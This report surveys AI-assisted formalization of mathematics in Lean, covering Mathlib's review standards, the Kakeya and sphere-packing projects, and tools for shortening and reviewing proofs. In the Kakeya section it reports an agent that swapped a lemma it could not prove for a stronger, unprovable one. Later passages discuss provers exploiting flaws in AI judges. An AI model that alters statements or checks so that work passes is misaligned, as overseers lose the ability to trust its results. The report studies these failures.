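When a famous result comes with Lean code, other people can check it quickly. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed it. They could do this within days, although nobody had yet understood the argument of about 17 million lines.

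Mathematicians can also formalize their own responses to a machine's result. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, whose paper is in Armstrong's table, responded to OpenAI's blow-up solution of the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's example uses a smooth external force, and they proved that the force can't be made analytic, which is a stronger condition than smoothness. Formalizing the proof in Lean took one or two days.

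Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that authors understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, whether or not software has checked them. It treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and recommends that departments give credit for turning verified machine proofs into readable mathematics.

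### Library search, small gaps and new results

When an agent writes the code, it also searches Mathlib, so few users now need to search by hand. Agents don't always search well. Users of Numina Fuse, a tool for supervising agents, found that agents re-proved lemmas instead of reusing existing ones, so the developers added a separate agent that only looks for existing results. Dmitriy Traytel, who had Claude formalize a paper in Isabelle, occasionally had to suggest that it look in Isabelle's archive before defining a new concept.

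People who already work in Lean routinely fill small gaps by leaving a `sorry` in place of a lemma's proof and asking an agent to prove it. Many mathematicians who don't use Lean also ask AI to prove lemmas, but in ordinary language, so they have to check the answers by reading them. One respondent to a survey of young mathematicians admitted to using AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like".

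Using a formal proof to find new results is much less common. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, explains that once a theorem is in Lean, its author can change a number in the statement and see which steps fail. For example, a project led by Terence Tao formalized a theorem about certain subsets of vector spaces, with a bound of 2K¹². Another mathematician later lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing a constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. The formal version was then apparently easy to update.

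In that example, a person found the improvement and the formal proof made it easy to check. Agents could try thousands of such changes automatically, but neither Lee nor Taylor reports a new theorem found this way. Taylor does guide the definitions and statements himself and have an agent write the proofs when he wants to explore the overall structure of a proof or a research field.

### Numina Fuse and Aristotle

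Project Numina built Numina Fuse in early 2026 for mathematicians who want to follow an agent's work as it happens. The user sees the source papers, a written plan of the proof, a graph of the lemmas and the Lean code side by side. The user can also give the agents requests such as "prove the remaining lemmas in this file", and they keep working after the user closes the browser. A change reaches the main version of the project only when a person merges it.

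Asher and colleagues report on Fuse's largest project, a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. From May to early September, people and agents used Fuse to write most of the definitions and main statements. The most important human contribution was correcting statements. In one case, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger, unprovable statement, and a mathematician noticed the change. People later found three similar errors.

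The project then outgrew Fuse, so in the last two weeks one researcher directed Claude Fable 5.1 outside it and finished the proof, adding about 25,000 lines a day. A single Fuse session had produced about 10,000 lines a day on other problems. The finished project has around 650,000 lines, which would take about two months to read even at 10,000 lines a day.

Fable also found errors that people had missed. One proposition assumed that a family of thin tubes exactly fills a flat box, which is impossible, so an agent had proved it without doing any mathematics. This weakens the case for having people check every step, but not for having them check the important statements. Asher and colleagues conclude that people should focus on the definitions, the main theorems and the decision to release. The team has since published a desktop version that works with the user's own Claude Code or Codex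 account.

Reports of mathematicians using Aristotle, Harmonic's paid online prover, in their own research are harder to find than reports about Claude Code. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) is about a group project with 35,600 lines of Lean, nearly all written by people. After the project was finished, one person made a change that includes some code from Aristotle, which that person edited. This modest role is realistic for a service that proves individual results.

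In Ganesh's test, Aristotle scored below the AIProver system's 36.7%, and so also below plain Claude Code. This may be partly why users who already pay for a general agent don't add a second service.

### How many mathematicians do this?

In one of the few direct counts, Taylor reports that more than a dozen members of his research community have formalized their papers. The community had unusually good support, including a course, several talks, and a shared library for its field, which Muñoz-Lahoz maintains.

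Broader figures mostly measure something else:

- Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that this share was only 4% in April 2026. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures cover every kind of AI use, and part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it.
- The slides *Lean*, on Leonardo de Moura's website, count more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension and more than 9,000 GitHub projects that depend on Lean. Those users include students, programmers and AI developers, and one person can have several installations.
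- Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. About 85% answered a question about which tasks they use AI for, and most of the rest use it very little. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, and its organizers warn against treating it as rigorous data.

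AI has become common in mathematical research, but only a few enthusiastic groups seem to formalize their own papers, even though the method works well for them. Formalization could quickly become common too, since the guide came out only in November and the work no longer requires much knowledge of Lean.

### What it costs the user

AI subscriptions are cheap compared with the labour they replace, but many young mathematicians pay for them personally. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they pay, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves, 23% had access through a department or university, and 12% got free access from an AI company. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and that more than half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy it. One respondent feared that the job market would split between people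 who can afford the strongest models and people who can't. Unequal access to computing power was one of the few worries that respondents shared regardless of their general opinion of AI.

Users depend on a few companies as well. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes switching to a weaker model whenever he reached the token limit for the stronger one. Companies can also change their prices or withdraw a model in the middle of a project. Such changes disrupt the workflow more than the finished proof, which Lean or Isabelle can check without a language model.

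Traytel's project also shows that reading formal statements requires knowing both the prover and the mathematics. His agent formalized a paper on financial mathematics in three weeks, writing more than 100,000 lines. Traytel is an expert in Isabelle, but he calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics and says he can't discuss the mathematical side of the result. Most mathematicians know the mathematics but not the prover, which is easier to fix. Taylor needed only about ten hours of classes to check his own papers with confidence, because he already knew what the theorems were supposed to mean.

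A more serious loss is the understanding people gain by formalizing a proof themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues that most of the work is deciding how to express the definitions and arguments. The published version may be too general, too special, or hide a simple idea under long calculations. Lee saw this in the sphere-packing project. A technical part of Viazovska's proof would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team looked for and found a more direct argument.

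Taylor agrees that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard probably gives the deepest understanding of it, but he uses agents for a different purpose. Agents can also look for simpler arguments, as Armstrong asks them to do in the first prompt, but a mathematician learns from what they find only by reading the outline or the code.

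## Why does machine-written code fall short of Mathlib's standards?

Mathlib's maintainers have to keep everything they merge working indefinitely, so they can't accept the long, clumsy code that mathematicians can tolerate when they only want to check a theorem.

Suppose Mathlib had defined even numbers by n = 2k, as the example in the first section does, and later switched to n = k + k. The proof in that section would break, because its last step relies on the multiplication in the old definition. A proof that only cites the theorem "the sum of two even numbers is even" would still work. Reviewers therefore expect every new definition to come with basic lemmas about it, which programmers call its API, so that later proofs can use them instead of unfolding the definition.

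Mathlib uses k + k, which makes sense in any system with addition. It prefers general definitions in more advanced areas too. According to Lean Community, its calculus covers the p-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory, as well as the real numbers, and its manifolds can be infinite-dimensional. General definitions are less likely to need changing later, and a change can break the many projects that depend on Mathlib.

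Theorems should also assume as little and conclude as much as possible. If a theorem holds without assuming that a space is compact, dropping the assumption saves later users from proving compactness. Reviewers also check names, file locations, compile times and comments.

### One lemma in two forms

In February 2026, Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, a thread in the Lean community's chat, criticized a lemma about polynomials that an experienced contributor had obtained from Harmonic's Aristotle. The lemma was about a polynomial of lower degree exceeding one of higher degree. For example, 100n is larger than n² in absolute value for only 198 integers n. A version for a single use could look like this:

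```lean
theorem single_use (p q : Polynomial ℤ) (h : p.degree < q.degree) :
    {n : ℤ | |q.eval n| < |p.eval n|}.Finite := by
  sorry  -- a long argument about polynomials
```

Aristotle had apparently worked through the polynomial case directly, in a single proof of about 30 lines. Buzzard wanted the lemma to follow from a general fact about functions that grow at different rates:

```lean
open Asymptotics Filter

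theorem general_form {α E F : Type*} [Norm E] [Norm F] {l : Filter α}
    {f : α → E} {g : α → F} (h : f =o[l] g) :
    ∀ᶠ x in l, ‖f x‖ ≤ ‖g x‖ := by
  simpa using h.def one_pos
```

`f =o[l] g` means that f becomes negligible compared with g, and `∀ᶠ x in l` means "for almost all x". The filter `l` determines whether "almost all" means all sufficiently large x, all x close enough to some point, or all x with finitely many exceptions, among other possibilities. The polynomial lemma follows from the third choice, given a proof that a polynomial of lower degree is negligible compared with one of higher degree. The general form also applies to logarithms, sequences and vector-valued functions.

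Both forms are correct and would score the same on a benchmark. Buzzard complained that the contributor had shortened Aristotle's argument without asking whether it was the right one.

Generality also has drawbacks. A useful theorem can wait in the queue while its author generalizes it, and anyone who needs it in the meantime has to prove it again. Jireh Loreaux, who formalizes operator algebras, noted in the same thread that a concept can be too general. Fewer lemmas are then true of it, and users have to write extra code to connect it to the case they care about.

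### From submission to merging

A change to Mathlib starts as a pull request and goes through these steps, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*:

1. The contributor makes the change in a personal copy of the library and submits it, preferably in small pieces.
2. Automated tests compile the library with the change. Nothing that contains a `sorry` can enter the main version.
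3. If the tests pass, the pull request appears on a public review queue.
4. Anyone may review it. When a reviewer asks for changes, the pull request usually leaves the queue until the author has made them. This can happen several times.
5. One of Mathlib's official reviewers may recommend it for merging, and a maintainer makes the final decision.
6. A program called bors tests the approved change again and merges it.

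In August 2026, Rothgang counted 28 maintainers and 32 other official reviewers. About a third of merged pull requests had a reviewer's recommendation before a maintainer approved them.

Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, the latest published count. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reported just over 500, of which about 160 were waiting for review. Open pull requests can also be unfinished, waiting for their authors or blocked by another change, so the total overstates the reviewers' backlog. But the total is still growing, and *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (thequantummilkman) attributes part of the growth to AI coding tools.

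The Lean community tells contributors to expect a first review within a few weeks, or sooner if the change is small. It doesn't say how long merging takes, which depends on how many rounds of revision a pull request needs.

Rothgang advises new contributors to start small and work up to pull requests of 100–200 lines. At 200 lines each, a machine-written project of 60,000 lines would need 300 pull requests. The Fermat proof would need 65,000, and its code isn't suitable for Mathlib anyway.

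### The rules on AI

Mathlib allows AI, but contributors have to say which tools they used and how, partly because AI makes different mistakes from people and reviewers need to know what to look for. Contributors must also understand all the code and be able to vouch for it. They may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or in the community's chat, according to Rothgang.

The contribution page warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code missed Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". It says that contributors need to understand Lean and write it by hand to meet those standards, and that a pull request from someone unwilling to learn takes the maintainers more effort than it is worth. The warning was unchanged in June. In August, Rothgang's slides still described AI-generated code as not good enough and mentioned that further policy changes were under discussion.

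These are experts' judgements, not backed by published figures such as the share of AI-written pull requests that reviewers accept. Models have also improved since March. But the August judgement came after the unit distance proof and several other large AI formalizations, so the maintainers had seen that AI could write long, correct proofs.

Review is also how most contributors learn to write good Lean code. Lean Community notes that what newcomers learn this way is often worth more than the contribution itself. Many reviewers won't spend their limited time on a pull request unless its author is human.

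An exchange in February 2026 shows how much work a reviewer can face. Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered the community a selection from about 28,800 lines that a group of Claude agents had written under his direction. The number theorist David Loeffler found that a large fraction of the listed results were already in Mathlib, exactly or nearly. Others were statements without proofs. One definition named a famous identity without proving it, and another supposed identity consisted only of `True`.

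Paris replied that these gaps were deliberate, because the agents were meant to fill them later, and that the code also contained 981 proved theorems and lemmas. He stressed that he wasn't asking for the code to be merged. Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer speaking for himself, thought Loeffler had been extremely generous to look at it in such detail. Commelin wants AI-written code to prove useful in other projects before anyone considers it for Mathlib, because such code looks useful and polished whether or not it is.

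### What happened to the sphere-packing code

The sphere-packing project is the best-documented attempt to clean up machine-written code for a library. It grew out of a conversation in November 2023, when Maryna Viazovska met Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange at EPFL, after a talk by Buzzard. Hariharan wanted to learn her proof for dimension 8 by formalizing it with her.

According to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself. Other mathematicians joined in 2024 and built up the theory of sphere packings and modular forms that the proof needed. They opened the code to outside contributors in June 2025 and began weekly working sessions that autumn. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral advisor, has written that nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand it better and to build libraries that others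 could use.

In autumn 2025, Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months. The company submitted some of this work and then stopped communicating. On 29 January 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, invited Hariharan to coffee the next morning. Han asked for help with dimension 24 and then said that Gauss had already finished dimension 8.

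The team was shocked. Hariharan told Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* that part of the formalization was supposed to be the basis of a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said the company had been too small to improve Gauss while also working on the project. The company later tested the improved system on dimension 8 and was surprised to get a complete proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, promising that the company would be more careful.

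The mathematicians checked that Gauss hadn't changed their definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that it contained no obvious tricks. While they were checking, Gauss also completed dimension 24. The two groups announced both results together in February.

Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the proof for dimension 8 took five days, when the team had expected to need another six months. The company acknowledged that organizing and maintaining such proofs was harder than producing them, and promised to help keep the code usable. As a first step, it had Gauss clean up its own work, which cut the code for both dimensions from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

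Published line counts for dimension 8 alone don't agree. Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, report that Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 and that cleaning reduced it to 60,000. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026) gives a reduction from 200,000 to 50,000. Hariharan and colleagues' figures fit the company's total better, since the code for dimension 24 has around 120,000 lines.

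The shorter code still had problems. Hariharan (2026) opened a public thread about it in *Discussion for Autoformalization*. There, his collaborator Chris Birkbeck reported 161 new definitions, based on a list he had an AI agent compile. Most were minor and had no API. One just named the set of complex numbers with positive real part. A person would usually write such a set directly into the proof, since a new name only adds something to unfold.

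Birkbeck found one definition in Gauss's code that came with some API (lemmas for working with it). It defined the "width" of a cusp, which measures how far one can shift certain functions before they repeat. Gauss had defined the width only for groups of 2 × 2 integer matrices with determinant 1. Mathlib already had a more general definition, for groups of invertible 2 × 2 real matrices, and the lemmas Gauss had proved about its own version couldn't be applied to that one.

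Other parts of the code repeated the same patterns instead of turning them into lemmas. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems in Mathlib.

Shortening the code can make it less useful, because a program that keeps only what the main theorem needs will delete results that are useful elsewhere. The cleaning pass removed a general result about spaces of modular forms that Gauss had proved. The sphere-packing theorem didn't need it, but the team wanted it for Mathlib, and Poiroux restored it after Birkbeck asked.

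In their paper, Hariharan and colleagues planned to clean the code to Mathlib's standards, though they remarked that generating the proof had been easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that cleaning the code was more trouble than it was worth, so the team later threw it away and is redoing the formalization properly, "still with ample help from AI".

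Avigad and colleagues also accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project and conclude that the company contributed nothing to mathematics beyond demonstrating its technology. This seems too harsh, since the machine proof confirmed that the team's definitions could support a complete proof, which is useful to know before rewriting it, and Loeffler called the code's quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". Still, the people best placed to reuse the code decided that starting again was less work, which is strong evidence that it wasn't ready for a library. The system dates from early 2026, and newer agents may write code that is easier to clean.

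### Would a library without these standards collapse?

Buzzard had started the "sloplib" thread on 4 February, before the sphere-packing announcement, to ask whether Mathlib's standards were still necessary. He imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AI adds as much badly written but correct code as it can. AI also maintains the copy and updates it for new versions of Lean, with enough money to keep the models running. He asked how such a library would fail, if at all.

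He asked because AI can't work on the Langlands program in Lean until somebody formalizes the necessary definitions, and Mathlib was gaining them slowly. He guessed that Mathlib lacked about 1,000 definitions needed for the major new theorems in all areas of mathematics. A sloppy library might supply them in months instead of years.

Joseph Myers replied that the excess length might compound. If each proof is ten times too long, and each layer also contains ten times as many variants of the layer below as it needs, a theory with n layers could be 10ⁿ times too long. A three-layer theory that good authors could write in 1,000 lines would then take a million.

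This calculation assumes that agents keep duplicating earlier work. If they wrote every proof ten times too long but reused each lemma, the whole theory would be only ten times too long, however many layers it had. The total length therefore depends heavily on whether agents can find and reuse existing results. Gauss's version of cusp width is an example of the duplication Myers had in mind, and the searchable cards in Prove2Me are meant to prevent it.

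Rémy Degenne pointed out that AI had mostly proved theorems about Mathlib's carefully designed definitions, and he wondered how well it would do with sloppy ones of its own. The Fermat proof is a partial answer, since Claude built many layers of theory on definitions that agents had written. A big project of this kind therefore doesn't necessarily fail while it is being built, but this one lasted 11 days and had a single goal. Nobody has yet maintained such a library through years of changes to Lean, or had many groups use it for different purposes.

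Several people worried more about definitions than proofs, because Lean can't reject a definition for being awkward or too narrow. Buzzard recalled that schemes and group cohomology, two basic concepts in modern mathematics, each took three attempts to define well. He also asked a cheap version of Claude to define a connected reductive group, a concept needed for the Langlands program, and the result left out the condition that makes such a group "reductive". A stronger model might have done better, but Buzzard feared that reviewing such attempts would take longer than writing the definition himself.

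Alex Kontorovich was more optimistic. He listed the work that goes into a good formalization, such as designing definitions, testing them on simple lemmas, revising them and looking for the right level of generality, and asked which of these tasks AI could never learn. He imagined separate agents for shortening proofs, improving the structure and moving results to the right files. Myers answered that most AI developers seemed more interested in proving theorems than in this kind of work. His answer was about what companies were choosing to build, so it doesn't contradict Kontorovich's view of what AI could eventually do.

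Loreaux thought the project would probably fail, but his main objection was that it would serve only one purpose of formalization, checking that theorems are true, and would do little for explanation, teaching or the search for better abstractions. He estimated that readable code is at least ten times as hard to write as code that merely compiles, maintainable code ten times harder again, and code that is useful in future projects ten times harder still.

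Terence Tao offered his Equational Theories Project as an existing example of a useful sloplib. The project determined which of more than 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22 million questions. It formalized about 600,000 of the answers in Lean, and the rest follow from those by combining implications. Computers found almost all of the proofs and counterexamples, few of which give any insight. Tao thinks such collections can support a new kind of experimental mathematics but shouldn't replace ordinary research. His example doesn't test Myers's prediction, though, because most of the answers stand on their own instead of forming layers of theory.

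Other objections would remain even if the code were good. Filippo Nuccio argued that contributors have learned together how to build a library of formal mathematics, mostly by meeting Mathlib's high standards. He thought this knowledge would be very hard to recover if people stopped learning it this way. Patrick Massot was willing to assume that AI would one day write a better Mathlib than people can, and called the prospect a dystopia. He works on pure mathematics because people enjoy understanding it and building something together, and he has had about 650 collaborators through Mathlib.

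## What would bring machine-written proofs into maintained libraries?

Training usually rewards a prover for any proof that Lean accepts, however long, so one obvious remedy is to have a second program tidy up the proof afterwards. Developers have made a lot of progress on shortening proofs but much less on improving definitions. Most other proposals are about who reviews and repairs machine-written code when people don't have the time.

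### Shorter and faster proofs

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) introduced the first language model trained to simplify Lean proofs. Its developers trained the model with expert iteration and reinforcement learning, which are also used to train provers, but it starts from a finished proof and tries to write a shorter one. It can then shorten its own output again. On average, it shortened proofs by 87% on MiniF2F, 57% on PutnamBench and 49% on Seed-Prover's solutions to the 2025 IMO.

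A short proof can still be slow to check. Replacing a long argument with `by grind` can triple Lean's work, because `grind` has to search for the argument every time the file compiles. The Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, therefore scores each rewritten proof on length, checking cost and compatibility:

S = (100/3) × [(1 − L/L₀) + (1 − H/H₀) + c/k]

L is the new proof's length in tokens, H is the work needed to check it in heartbeats (Lean's unit of computation), and L₀ and H₀ are the values for the original proof. The last term is the share of k other Lean versions on which the new proof compiles. An unchanged proof that compiles on all of them scores 33.3.

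*Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which GPT-6.1 Sol proposes proofs and Lean measures them. A proof replaces the current best only if its score is higher. Compiling a whole file took about four and a half minutes in the case the team timed, which would have allowed very few attempts, so they inserted a small server into the file just before the theorem. Lean processes everything above that point once, and each new proof then takes about six seconds.

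The competition allowed $3 of model use per theorem, which paid for about 220 candidate proofs. Ten of the 60 theorems came from PutnamBench and the rest from five Lean code collections. On average, the proofs became 80% shorter and took 83% less computation to check. The competition also listed other versions of Lean for many of the theorems, and the new proofs passed all 67 compatibility checks against those versions.

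One of the largest reductions was in the proof of a 1964 Putnam problem, which asks for the size of a collection of subsets of a set with n elements. Any two subsets in the collection overlap, and no other subset overlaps all of them. The problem is to prove that the collection has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members. (With three elements, the four subsets that have at least two elements form such a collection.) The agent used a theorem about these collections that was already in Mathlib, which shortened the proof from 294 lines to 27 tokens and reduced the computation needed to check it by over 99%.

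Making more attempts helped more than splitting the work between a planner and a worker. Half-price tokens nearly doubled the number of candidates and raised the average score by one point. In earlier tests, the split lowered the average score by 2.5 points.

This is useful for a library because maintainers care about compile times, and a proof that cites an existing theorem is easier to maintain. But the formula can give higher scores to changes maintainers wouldn't want. Shortening one proof from 12 tokens to six raised its score from 33.3 to 43.3, even though the new version took 20% more computation to check.

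The competition also fixes every theorem's statement and scores each proof separately. Suppose 50 proofs in a project repeat the same 20-line calculation. A compressor might shorten each copy to five lines, but a library needs one lemma that all 50 proofs can cite. Shortening can also delete useful results, as it did in the sphere-packing project.

### Better definitions

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) tested whether agents can turn a finished proof into good library code if an expert tells them what is wrong with it. Their example was Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which says that a space's cohomology groups, a kind of algebraic invariant, are zero in degrees above the space's dimension. They wrote the Lean statement themselves and gave Claude Code a textbook proof. After nine days of work, Claude Code had written about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`.

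One of the two authors, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. Claude and Codex worked through the resulting checklist for about two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the new version.

| Criticism in the first review | Result in the second review |
|---|---|
| Confusing file names | Clear names and readable comments |
| Theorems too specific to reuse | Agents made every requested change but found almost no others themselves |
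| Proofs that keep unfolding definitions | Cleaner proofs, but a bloated set of supporting lemmas |
| Dozens of narrow or unnecessary definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The expert considered only one of the agents' 62 definitions well done. It describes how a closed subset sits inside a space, and the agent probably copied it from Mathlib's corresponding definition for open subsets.

Many of the others just gave a new name to something simple. One said that n is less than the dimension of a space, for which Lean already has the symbol `<`. Here is a smaller version of the same mistake:

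```lean
def IsBelow (n m : ℕ) : Prop := n < m

theorem ne_of_isBelow (n m : ℕ) (h : IsBelow n m) : n ≠ m := by
  omega
```

The proof fails because `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic, doesn't unfold `IsBelow`. The proof would work if `h` were stated directly as `n < m`. Anyone who uses the definition later has to unfold it first.

The checklist also included a proper set of lemmas about cohomology. The agents added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one, until the file had almost 800 lines. A person would have looked for a few basic properties from which the rest follow. The agents did much better with dimension, a simpler concept.

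Ilin and Nugent conclude that agents are good at tasks with a clear test for completion, such as removing an old name everywhere. A definition has no such test, because its quality depends on theorems that nobody has tried to prove yet. The study covers only one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author, and its models date from spring 2026. It is still direct evidence that expert feedback alone didn't fix the agents' definitions.

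Simple rules helped in one case. The agents kept raising Lean's limit on how much work it does to check a proof, at one point to 64 times the default. Requiring the default limit raised the number of `sorry`s from three to 24. The agents recovered partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas, which also made the code better organized.

Researchers have had some success with small lemmas. The MathlibLemma project looks for facts that experts take for granted but Mathlib lacks, and has a model state and prove them. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that some of these lemmas are now in Mathlib, after human review. This shows that reviewers will accept machine-written material, though such lemmas are useful mostly because Mathlib's existing definitions are good.

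ProofOptimizer and the competition entry both start from a theorem somebody has already stated, so neither learns to choose definitions. To reward a good definition, a training program would probably have to measure the definition's later use, for example by how much it shortens proofs of other theorems. That takes far more computation than checking one proof.

### Machine review

Machine-written proofs would still need reviewers even if their code were better. According to the Mathlib Initiative's roadmap, which Xie and colleagues cite, review is the main limit on Mathlib's growth, with a backlog of roughly 300 pull requests and a median wait of about two weeks.

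In February 2026, Kim Morrison invited Mathlib contributors to try botbaki, an AI reviewer. A contributor requests a review by mentioning the bot in a comment on a pull request, and people can then rate its suggestions. A separate program uses the ratings to revise the bot's instructions.

Morrison, Gouëzel and Myers (2026), in *botbaki*, describe only one detailed trial, on a single pull request. Sébastien Gouëzel found that the bot had caught two mistakes, a misnamed lemma and a repeated command. It had also made two bad suggestions, one of which was to replace a good `grind` proof. Joseph Myers noticed that it recommended `omega`, which Mathlib's contributors now avoid. Gouëzel still thought the result was "quite nice" and worth developing. A bot that is right half the time can help an experienced reviewer, but a newcomer may not know which suggestions to ignore.

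Larger tests use Mathlib's history to measure agreement with human reviewers. Xie's team collected 15,895 versions of pull requests, all of which had compiled. They labelled a version "ready" if Mathlib had accepted it, and "not ready" if its author later revised it or the pull request was never merged. They tested two coding agents on 500 versions of each kind.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the ready versions but identified only 12% of the versions that weren't ready. It objected to about 83 of the 1,000 versions, and about 60 of those objections were correct. Its objections may therefore be worth reading, but its approval is weak evidence that a version is ready. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also identified 12% of the versions that weren't ready, and it often ran out of time or returned an answer in the wrong format.

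*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) got better results by comparing the first submitted version of a theorem or definition with the version Mathlib accepted. A model that can search the library scores each version separately on five qualities, including how well it uses the library and how well it states the theorem. The test counts a success when the accepted version scores higher.

Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 80.8% of 218 pairs, at $1.39 per pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 63.5%, at 3 cents per pair. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, a proof rebuilt a result that Mathlib already had, while the accepted version cited that result in one line. All six models gave the rebuilt proof a lower score.

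These percentages probably overstate how well the models would do as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 helped choose the pairs, keeping those with significant differences, so the test leaves out many close calls. The accepted versions are also in Mathlib, which the models may have seen in training. And the models only had to pick the better of two versions, while a reviewer has to decide whether a single version is good enough to merge, as the models in Xie's test did.

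The scores were also unstable. When Caldwell reran the same model on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. He suggests using a less noisy score to train models to write better code. That could help, but a prover trained this way would also learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks, just as provers learn to exploit flaws in a proof checker.

Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, goes further and leaves the review of new mathematics entirely to AI. People instruct the reviewing models to look for empty statements and for work that merely moves a difficulty elsewhere. Separate sets of instructions cover generality, reuse, naming and other qualities. The project also has prototypes for comparing reviewers' work, using both human and AI judges. For now, somebody has to start each review from the command line, because automatic reviews are switched off.

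### What does each update break?

Lean Pool is an archive of independent formalization projects that AI agents maintain. The paper *Lean Pool* (2026) reports how many projects stop compiling when Lean and Mathlib change.

| Upgrade of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30 to 4.31 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.31 to 4.32 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.32 to 4.33 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
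| Between two test releases of 4.33 | 145 | 19 (13%) |

A project fails if any part of it does, so these numbers don't mean that most of the code was broken. A project with 2,000 proofs, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking, fails about 63% of the time. Large machine-written projects therefore need repairs after almost every release.

Mathlib's maintainers use a deprecation system to limit the damage from changes that would break other people's code (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025). When a maintainer renames a lemma, for example, the old name can keep working for a while and produce a warning that gives the new one. The system doesn't help much when a definition changes or a tactic behaves differently.

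Agents can do many of the repairs. *Lean Pool* describes a program that, for each upgrade, compiles every project unchanged, assigns the failures to agents and then compiles the repaired projects together. Moving to the final release of Lean 4.33 took a second round of work after the first repairs, but the whole archive eventually passed. Tau Ceti checks every hour for a recent version of Mathlib to move to, and agents fix whatever breaks.

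Advice from older versions of Lean can hinder proof rewriting. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes an agent that looks up strategies for rewriting proofs. The agent did not do consistently better with a collection from all versions of Lean than with no collection, probably because some of the strategies no longer worked. The perfect compatibility score in the proof-shortening competition is encouraging, but the agent could test its proofs on each of those versions while writing them, which is impossible for versions that have not been released yet.

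A successful repair also doesn't guarantee that a theorem still means the same thing. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that an update can change definitions or statements in projects that still compile. But a project that stays on an old version misses corrections. Suppose a library contained the faulty definition of a prime from the section on checking proofs, and its maintainers corrected it. The false proof of the twin prime conjecture would then fail, but a project still using the old version would compile and appear to prove the conjecture. An agent told only to make the code compile might even restore the faulty definition. Someone therefore has to review changes to definitions and important statements after each upgrade, even if agents handle the proofs.

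### Libraries with different standards

If machine-written code can't meet Mathlib's standards, another option is to put it somewhere else. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a library called "merely true", whose name describes its only standard. thequantummilkman quotes the rules in full:

- A program merges every contribution that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms. No person reviews it.
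- Contributors must be identifiable people, laboratories or companies.
- Anyone may rewrite or delete existing code. People who vandalize the library or keep undoing each other's changes get increasingly long suspensions.
- When Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the library moves too and deletes every file that no longer compiles. The old version stays available, and agents may repair the deleted files and put them back.

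Morrison and Commelin hoped that the library would supply shared training data and perhaps some mathematics that people could use. The proposal saves reviewers' time, but thequantummilkman objects to the deletion rule because large parts of the library could regularly disappear. If each monthly release removed a tenth of the files and nobody restored them, 28% would remain after a year. Files that depended on a deleted file would also fail. He would rather replace each broken proof with `sorry` and have an AI try to repair it.

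Allowing `sorry` would also let people post theorems they can state but not yet prove, which would give provers new problems to work on. But users would have to check whether each theorem has a complete proof.

His other main objection is that somebody would still have to settle arguments about deletions. He suggests accepting a rewrite only if it improves a numerical score based on length, style warnings and compile time. One part of the score adds up the squares of the proofs' lengths, so a single proof of 100 tokens counts for 10,000 and ten proofs of 10 tokens count for 1,000 in total. This rewards splitting long proofs into lemmas, even if nobody else needs those lemmas. Deleting theorems would also improve the score unless the rules protected them. He expects the score to have strange effects at first and to need adjustment.

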